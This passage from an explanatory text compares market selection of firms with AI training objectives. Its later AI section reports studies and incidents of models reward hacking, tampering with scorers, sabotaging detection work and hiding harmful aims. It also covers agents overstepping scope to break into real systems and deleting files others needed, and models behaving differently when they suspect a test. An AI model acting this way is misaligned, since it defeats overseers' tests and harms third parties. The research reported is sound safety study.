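A reserve of 9 is the most profitable, but it guarantees that the firm will eventually fail. Nine losses in a row would ruin the firm even when the reserve is full. The chance of this in any given nine rounds is about 1 in 3,800, and it never shrinks because the reserve never grows.

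Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, proved this for a much more general model, in which managers can also choose how risky the firm's business is. They define profit as the expected value of all payments to the owners, with later payments discounted. The policy that maximises it always has a finite maximum reserve, because each extra unit of cash adds less safety than the last but delays a payment by just as much. A firm that follows this policy therefore fails in finite time with probability 1. When its cash is low, the firm chooses the business with the least risk relative to its earnings. Near the maximum reserve, it chooses the business with the highest average earnings, however risky.

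Other policies pay the owners and may still last for ever. If earnings average *m* per round with variance *s*, and a firm with cash *y* pays out a fixed amount *w* that is less than *m*, its chance of surviving for ever in Dutta and Radner's model is

$$1-e^{-2(m-w)y/s}$$

In the example, *m* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.96, so a firm that starts with 3 units and pays out 0.1 per round has about a 46% chance of surviving. Its payments are worth at most 10 to the owners, compared with 11.7 from the most profitable policy.

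Dutta and Radner argue that a firm that does not maximise profit can still attract investors, because investors demand only the going rate of return, which is usually lower than what the best firms could earn. If a firm could return 12% and the market requires 10%, its manager can pay investors five sixths of what a profit maximiser would and keep the rest as extra reserves. When new firms of both kinds keep arriving, the share of profit maximisers among the survivors falls towards zero.

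Profit maximisers can take a very long time to become a small share of firms. Suppose two firms open in every round, one with a reserve of 9 and one with the fixed payment of 0.1. The number of maximisers levels off at about 391, while the number of firms that will never fail grows by about 0.46 per round. After 10,000 rounds, maximisers make up about 8% of the total. If each round is a quarter of a year, that takes 2,500 years, and the average maximiser lives for almost a century. The theorem refutes the claim that selection must leave only profit maximisers, but it does not show that maximisers are rare in any actual market.

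The result also depends on how final failure is. Investors may rescue a bankrupt firm, although Dutta and Radner expect them to give up eventually if each rescue costs more than the last. Shareholders may also take over a firm that hoards too much cash, which would limit hoarding if takeovers were cheap.

The same conflict arises for investors. Someone who can repeatedly bet at even odds with a 60% chance of winning maximises their expected wealth by staking everything each time, but after ten bets they have only a 0.6% chance of having any money left. Staking 20% of their wealth each time makes it grow fastest in the long run. Blume and Easley explain that asset markets select for long-run growth, so a rational investor with other preferences can lose out to an irrational one. But if investors are equally patient and can trade on every possible event, those with correct beliefs win in the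 end. When some events can't be traded on, over-optimistic investors may push prices so high that rational ones save less and gradually disappear from the market.

### Spite and managers with another goal

Rivalry can also favour firms that do not maximise profit. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm with enough influence over prices can become more likely to survive than its rivals by giving up some profit, if this hurts them more. Suppose two firms, A and B, make the same product for £6 a unit, and the price in pounds is 18 minus their total output. If each maximises its own profit given what the other makes, both produce 4 units and earn £16. If A makes 5 units while B stays at 4, the price falls from £10 to £9. A's profit falls by £1 to £15, and B's falls by £4 to £12. If lower profits make failure more likely, A is slightly more likely to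 fail than before, but less likely to fail than B. A small firm among thousands could not do this, because its output would hardly affect the price.

In 1987 Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed that an owner who wants only profit can gain by giving the manager a different goal. Suppose firms A and B compete, and A's owner pays the manager according to an equal mixture of profit and sales revenue. B knows this, so it expects A's manager to produce more than a profit maximiser would. B then cuts its own output to avoid pushing the price down further, which raises A's profit.

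| Situation | Output of A and B | Profit of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 4 and 4 | £16 and £16 |
| A overproduces out of spite | 5 and 4 | £15 and £12 |
| A's manager values sales and profit equally | 6 and 3 | £18 and £9 |
| Both owners reward sales in the way that suits them best | 4.8 and 4.8 | £11.52 and £11.52 |

A's owner could not get the £18 by telling the manager to maximise profit, because B would then expect A to produce only 4 units. Here a mismatch between the inner and outer objectives helps achieve the outer one, as the thirst penalty did for Singh and colleagues' simulated animals. But that penalty made up for a learner's limits, whereas the sales bonus changes what a rival does and so works even if the manager plans perfectly. If B's owner copies the scheme, both firms end up worse off than if neither had used it. The effect also depends on B seeing the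 manager's contract and believing that A won't change it. If firms compete by setting prices instead of output, owners may prefer managers who care less about sales.

### A laboratory test of survival against profit

Dutta and Radner's argument needs some firms, whatever their aims, to have policies that give them a chance of surviving for ever. A manager might choose such a policy because they value survival for its own sake. Ryan Oprea ran an experiment to test whether people favour survival over profit, using a setup that closely resembles the example with the reserve. Each participant managed a cash account whose balance rose or fell five times a second, rising slightly more often than it fell. Before each period, they set a barrier, and the computer paid them any cash above it. If the balance reached zero, the account was bankrupt for the rest of the period. Each period ended at a random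 moment, and any cash left in the account disappeared. Participants knew that only the cash paid out to them counted towards their earnings.

In one version of the experiment, the most profitable barrier also let most accounts survive, and participants moved towards it with practice. In another, the most profitable barrier let only 15% of accounts survive, and *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* reports that participants persistently kept too much cash, apparently to avoid bankruptcy.

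Oprea (2014), in *Supplement to "Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment"*, reports several attempts to remove this bias. In one, each participant's barrier applied to four accounts, which gave them four times as much feedback and about an 80% chance that at least one account would survive. The best barrier was about 11, but after 50 periods the typical participant still set it at 23, compared with 24.5 in a group with one account each. In other sessions, participants could change the barrier at any time. When survival was unlikely at the best barrier, they chose similar levels whether that barrier was about 10 or about 22, so their choices hardly followed profit.

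Ordinary caution does not explain the hoarding. Cash left in the account could vanish at any moment, so higher barriers made earnings more variable as well as lower on average. A very cautious participant would have withdrawn everything immediately and accepted certain bankruptcy.

The experiment is good evidence that people can treat survival as a goal even when it earns them nothing. Nobody selected the participants for having kept earlier accounts alive, so the experiment does not show that markets produce this goal. It suggests one source of the varied behaviour among new firms that Dutta and Radner's model requires.

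### Inefficient plants and uniform prices

Similar firms in the same industry differ widely in efficiency. If markets removed every firm that fell short of maximum profit, these firms would be about equally efficient. In a 2011 survey, the economist Chad Syverson reported that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. In China and India, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found average ratios of more than five to one.

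Some of this gap comes from how productivity is measured. Most studies measure output by its value, so a plant that can charge high prices looks efficient. A plant with better-trained workers may also look efficient, because it appears to use the same inputs as its rivals. But an experiment in India suggests that some of the gap is real and that owners could have closed it. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave a random selection of textile plants free advice from management consultants on practices such as recording faults and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. These plants had survived for years without these simple improvements, as Alchian's account would predict if their competitors had not made them either.

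Large firms in rich countries also seem to miss profits. In 2019 Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow showed that most American food, drugstore and general retail chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their shops, although local incomes and competition vary widely. They estimated that the typical chain could earn $16 million more a year by adjusting prices to local demand. Managers in the industry often gave inertia and concern for the brand as reasons for uniform pricing. Brand concerns could mean the estimate is too high, because customers who resent paying more than people in the next town might shop elsewhere. Differences in average prices between chains were much closer to the most profitable pattern than differences between shops in the same chain.

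A firm can therefore get its large decisions roughly right and still earn less than it could on many smaller ones. Bankruptcy provides only one bit of information about all these decisions together, so it is unlikely to correct a mistake that costs a healthy chain a small part of its profit.

### Targets inside the firm

A firm's targets create another level of selection, because employees plan too. Many sales staff earn a bonus or a higher commission rate once their quarterly or annual sales pass a set amount. The target is a proxy for profit, and staff can raise their pay by changing when a sale happens instead of making more sales.

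Suppose a software company pays 5% commission on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 20% on anything above that. A saleswoman who has already sold $1 million is about to close a $500,000 deal. She earns $100,000 if the customer signs this quarter, but only $25,000 if it signs early next quarter, when she starts again from zero. If she offers a 30% discount for signing now, she still earns $70,000, while the company gives up $150,000 it could have had by waiting.

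In 1998 Paul Oyer found signs of this behaviour across American manufacturing. Companies end their financial years in different months, so he could separate the effect of targets from the effects of Christmas or the weather. Sales tended to be higher at the end of a company's own financial year and lower at the start of the next. This shows that the timing of targets matters, but company totals can't show whether staff moved sales between years, cut prices or worked harder near the deadline.

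Ian Larkin's 2014 study of a large software vendor examines individual decisions more closely. The vendor's commission rate rose steeply with sales in a quarter, so Larkin could work out when each salesperson would gain from closing a deal. Salespeople agreed to much lower prices in the quarters when closing a deal increased their commission, and he estimated that this mispricing cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue.

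This is unusually direct evidence of an inner objective, because the commission scheme is a written formula and the staff's choices followed it where it conflicted with the company's interest. The scheme may still have been worthwhile, since steep commissions may also attract good salespeople and make them work harder, and the 6–8% leaves out those benefits. If rival vendors use similar schemes, competition is unlikely to drive any of them out for doing so.

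### Whether firms copy themselves

Natural selection can build up small improvements over many generations because offspring closely resemble their parents. *Evolution as Backstop* argues that markets cannot do this. Firms vary, and bankruptcy selects among them, but a successful firm cannot clone itself. A new division may have none of the qualities that made its parent successful, and firms often lose those qualities as they age. If firms could copy themselves faithfully, the essay argues, the descendants of one superbly run company would by now have taken over every industry.

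The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, separates the effects of selection and copying. Let *z* be a firm's efficiency and *w* the factor by which its capital grows in a year. The change in average efficiency, weighted by capital, is

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathbb{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

where a bar marks an average. The covariance measures how strongly efficient firms outgrow the others. The last term measures how much each firm's efficiency changes over the year, including the efficiency of any new branches.

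Suppose half of an industry's capital is in firms with an efficiency of 120 and half is in firms with an efficiency of 80. The better firms grow by 20% and the worse ones shrink by 20%. Selection alone raises the average efficiency from 100 to 104. But if each firm keeps only a quarter of its difference from the original average, the better firms fall to 105 and the worse ones rise to 95, so the average rises only to 101. If every firm also loses 1 point because its good habits decay, the average stays at 100, even though selection is as strong as before.

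The equation does not require firms to have offspring, because a firm that lasts and expands also passes on its methods. How well firms copy themselves is therefore a matter of degree. Syverson's survey reports that about 60–80% of a plant's productivity lead remains a year later. At that rate, the plants in the example would keep 2.4–3.2 of their 4 points after one year. After five years, only 8–33% of a lead would remain, far too little for improvements to accumulate as they do in genes.

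Firms can also copy one another's methods. Alchian treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, and thought that imperfect imitators sometimes innovate by accident. Nelson and Winter compared a firm's routines to genes. Organisation theorists later disputed whether Darwinian principles apply to populations of organisations. According to Dollimore, Reydon and Scholz deny that they do. Dollimore replies that the principles can apply if one properly specifies what is inherited, and stresses the passing on of knowledge.

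The success of copying varies between industries. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that almost all the growth of labour productivity in American retailing in the 1990s came from more productive new shops replacing less productive ones that closed. New branches of large national chains accounted for a disproportionate share of that growth. A chain that opens its five-hundredth shop with the same layout, software and suppliers comes close to cloning itself, a clear exception to the claim in *Evolution as Backstop*. The Indian textile firms were much worse at copying. When Bloom and colleagues returned about nine years later, the plants that had received advice had dropped about half of the new practices, often after a manager left. Many of the practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms.

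Copying also affects whether a market favours survival or profit. The firm with a maximum reserve of 9 pays its owners about 81 units on average before it fails, which is enough to start 27 new firms with 3 units each. If those firms worked as well as the first, its methods could spread much faster than those of a firm that hoards its cash. Dutta and Radner leave this out by assuming that new firms of each kind arrive at a fixed rate, but they accept that the market would select profit maximisers if investors could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. A retail chain is much closer to that condition than an Indian textile mill, so selection should favour profit more strongly in retailing and survival more strongly among the mills.

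## Behaviour of current AI systems

Nobody writes down the inner objective of a trained AI model, and researchers can rarely read it from the network. Most of the evidence therefore comes from how models behave, especially when they act in ways their developers did not want.

### Four explanations for one failure

Suppose training rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. A user later finds that the agent has written a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. At least four explanations are possible, and each predicts something different.

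| Explanation | What happened | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly specified outer objective | Training rewarded programs like this one | The behaviour earns full marks from the training scorer |
| Different inner objective | The agent pursues something that went along with reward in training | In new situations the agent acts skilfully but earns low marks |
| Pursuit of the score | The agent aims for whatever the scorer counts | The behaviour changes when the scorer changes, and stops when nothing keeps score |
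| Plain error | The agent misunderstood the task or lacked the skill | Clearer instructions or more ability remove the behaviour |

More than one explanation can be true at once. The score used in training may be flawed, and the agent may also be pursuing the score, perhaps because training on flawed scores taught it to.

### The coin at the end of the level

The clearest example of an agent learning a different objective comes from a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, which has randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of points in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

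The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The reward was correct, because only the coin earned points, so an agent pursuing points would have gone to the coin. Plain error is also a poor explanation, given how skilfully the agent played.

An agent with this failure can still collect many coins, because the coin is often on its way. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a rerun in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

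"Go right" and "go to the wall" would both explain the agent's behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which supports "go right". But the critic, the part of the training system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin did not significantly change them. The same training therefore produced two different proxies for the coin.

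Agents learned different proxies in other games. When agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, agents earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained where keys were scarce. When there were twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

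More varied training helped, but more in some games than in others. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agents. In a DeepMind replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of a level learned to go to coins anywhere in it. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, the agents kept going to the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large area during training.

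To separate a wrong goal from incompetence, the researchers compared two descriptions of the path τ that a system takes. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some goal, and the other treats it as a device with fixed responses. If the two descriptions are equally likely beforehand, the probability of the first is

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)+p_{\text{device}}(\tau)}$$

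In a small grid world, this probability was above 99.9% for a system that reliably went to where its goal used to be, and about 7% for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as the world gets larger.

A high probability shows only that a goal describes the behaviour well, not that the system searches. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. The CoinRun network may have learned only a strong tendency to move right.

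### Search in writing

Reasoning models are much better candidates for inner optimisers than models that answer directly, because they write out attempts, check them and often drop one for another before they answer. The text stores these attempts, much as a chess program's memory stores possible moves. Gradient descent is the outer optimiser, and the search in the text is the inner one.

Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) proved in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* that writing out steps can amount to repeated learning. They studied a single simplified attention layer that estimates the value of a situation, meaning the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. Its input is a record of past situations and rewards. At each step, the model writes a new estimate into its input, then improves on it in the next step.

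In the simplest case, the same situation repeats for ever and gives a reward *R* each time. The estimate *w* then changes according to

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,(R+\gamma w-w)$$

where α is the step size and γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step it is delayed. If *R* is 1, γ is 0.5 and α is 1, the estimates are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and they approach the true value of 2. Each step halves the error.

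Longer reasoning cannot make up for misleading data in the input, though. If rewards vary by chance and those in the input happen to average 0.9, the estimates approach 1.8 however long the model continues. Xie and colleagues proved that, more generally, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor that depends on how much data the input contains. They also proved that parameters implementing this procedure give the lowest possible training loss, which is a reason to expect training to find them.

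That small model refines one estimate, while a large reasoning model can write down several plans and reject all but one. It often also writes down the standard it uses to judge them, such as "every test has to pass". This meets the strict definition of an optimiser better than anything researchers have found inside a language model's layers. But the standard usually comes from the user's request and changes with every task. Training instead leaves the model with a tendency to interpret requests in certain ways, for example to treat "make the tests pass" as a request for working software or just for passing tests. A reasoning model's inner objective is therefore easiest to see where its instructions leave room for choice.

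A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of its search. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its security tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models often cheated without discussing it in their written reasoning. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

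### What else changes when a model learns to cheat

A model is *reward hacking* when it gets a high score without doing the task properly. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an experiment on what else a model learns from reward hacking. They took a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it information about ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew a model could exploit.

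The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it began to do worse on every test of wider misconduct, although the training had not rewarded any of it. When they asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to hide harmful aims behind a harmless answer.

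The model cheated because the outer objective was badly specified and it learned to do what that objective rewarded. The sabotage is harder to explain this way, since it had never earned any reward. Error is also a poor explanation, because the model's reasoning set out a harmful aim. The most likely explanation is that training on cheating strengthened a broader tendency to act like the kind of character that cheats.

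One of the remedies supports this explanation. The researchers changed a line of the instructions used during training to tell the model that exploiting the tasks was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its wider misconduct fell by 75–90%. The tasks and rewards were the same, so the difference must come from the meaning the instructions gave to cheating. Mallen and Shlegeris's proposal to match instructions to what the reward favours relies on the same effect.

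Preventing the model from cheating also worked, as did more varied safety training. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations was less effective. It made the model behave well in conversations, but the misconduct continued when the model worked as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have wrongly concluded that the problem was gone.

The experiment shows that reward hacking can spread into other misconduct, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and selected tasks where cheating worked.

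Cheating can also spread between models without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which were based on six leading models and could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, compared with 94% after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat.

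Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat, which helps to separate pursuit of the score from other explanations. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", but most also copied one labelled "rejected". Acceptance therefore mattered, but an agent pursuing only acceptance would have little reason to copy a cheat that had failed. Many agents seem to have treated a teammate's work as an example to follow, a habit that a model could easily acquire by first learning to predict human text.

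The effect also carried over to new tasks. When agents were given a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. This can happen without any change to the parameters, as long as the earlier task affects which standard the agent applies to the next one.

### How often models cheat

Rates of cheating differ widely between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, including one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios use 11 environments and that the testers repeated each variant five times.

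| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The best and worst models differ by a factor of nearly 80, and Google's three models in the table differ by a factor of almost eight, so training capable agents does not inevitably produce frequent cheating. AISI's tests also support this. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, but more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less. AISI concludes that the details of training matter a great deal.

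If real tasks resembled the tests, an agent with a 0.8% cheating rate would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

It is hard to tell from the rates why a model cheats, because Gray Swan's definition covers several kinds of behaviour. According to Faisal, it includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The agent may have pursued free space regardless of the harm, or it may not have realised that anyone needed the file. A tester could check by running the task again with a clear notice that the file was in use, since an agent that had made an honest mistake would then leave it alone.

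### Misunderstanding the rules or ignoring them

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 security challenges under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 attempts for cheating. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the challenges but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

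The strictest instructions explained the rules and also made cheating a bad way to get a high score, so their effect doesn't show that misunderstanding caused about three quarters of the cheating. They would reduce cheating both in a model that had misunderstood the rules and in one that already understood them and was pursuing the score. A cleaner experiment would explain the rules to some agents without mentioning a penalty, and tell others that their work would not be scored.

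Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating after reading an explicit list of what not to do, so ignorance of the rules probably doesn't explain their cheating. In four models, the stricter instructions increased cheating.

Asking the models afterwards doesn't settle the matter. When AISI questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some described a forbidden action as allowed, which could be a false excuse or, as AISI points out, a misunderstanding.

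The strongest sign that AI agents pursue the score comes from an incident in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automatic scorer worked, although some risked failing their own tasks to get information for other agents. An agent that cared only about its own score would not take that risk, so even here the score may not have been the whole objective.

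Developers can also be too quick to blame plain error. In four incidents during security evaluations, Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress that the incidents reflected the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals" and later withdrew the statement.

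Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security, but also motivated reasoning by the models and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A further case supports this account because nobody had misconfigured anything. AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

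A narrow drive to finish the task fits two of the four explanations. Training may have rewarded success without penalising harm along the way, in which case the outer objective was badly specified. Or training may have penalised harm in the situations it covered, but the model learned an objective that left harm out. Only the developer can tell these apart, by replaying the model's actions through the scorer that trained it, and outsiders would need access to the developer's training records to check the result.

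### When a model suspects a test

All these measurements reflect a model's behaviour elsewhere only if it behaves the same way in tests. Suppose a model cheats in 8% of runs when it believes the task is real and never cheats when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs, testers will measure a cheating rate of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in Gray Swan's table, has the same rate. Nothing shows that it behaves this way, but the rate alone cannot rule it out.

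Suspicion of being tested can also make a model behave worse. If it believes it is in a simulation, it may do things it would avoid if it thought real people could get hurt. The four incidents that began with a false assurance may be examples. A model's awareness of a test therefore makes the results less informative, but does not bias them in a predictable direction.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being tested. Both explanations predict better behaviour, so more tests of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement. Researchers could instead make some tests much harder to recognise and compare the results. If they could find where a network represents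 that it is being tested, they could also suppress that representation and see whether the network behaved differently, much as the Sokoban researchers edited planned routes.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents in everyday use, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. The model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and only 6.0% as reward hacking. Agents that do too much may therefore be a more common problem for users than agents that game a score. But nobody has verified the complaints, and users are likely to miss successful cheating. The collection also can't show how often agents misbehave, because it doesn't count the tasks that went well.

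### Low risk now and a warning about the next three years

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. Its reasons were that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The report lists as a limitation that the models may be more aware of being tested than Anthropic believes.

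METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

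The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. Their verdict is about danger rather than objectives, so a model with the wrong inner objective and little ability to act on it would also count as low risk.

In November, Paul Christiano gave a much more alarming forecast at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Forbes Australia quoted him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

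Some models rarely cheat, which counts against the version of this concern in which training on scores always produces agents that game them. OpenAI's best model completed more than 99% of Gray Swan's runs without cheating. But Christiano's forecast is about more capable models, which may be better at finding flaws in the grading and at hiding what they do. A fall in measured cheating could mean that developers have fixed flaws in the scoring, that models have acquired better objectives, or that models have learned to recognise tests.

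METR's conclusion is also consistent with Christiano's forecast. If the risk is low because models are not yet capable enough, it will rise as they improve, unless the evidence about their objectives improves too. A takeover would require much more than a habit of cheating. An agent that games a coding test may have no aim beyond that test, so even Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% is weak evidence that it seeks power. The forecast would gain support if more capable models cheated mainly when they had good reason to think nobody was checking, and lose support if their cheating stayed rare in tests they could not distinguish from real work.
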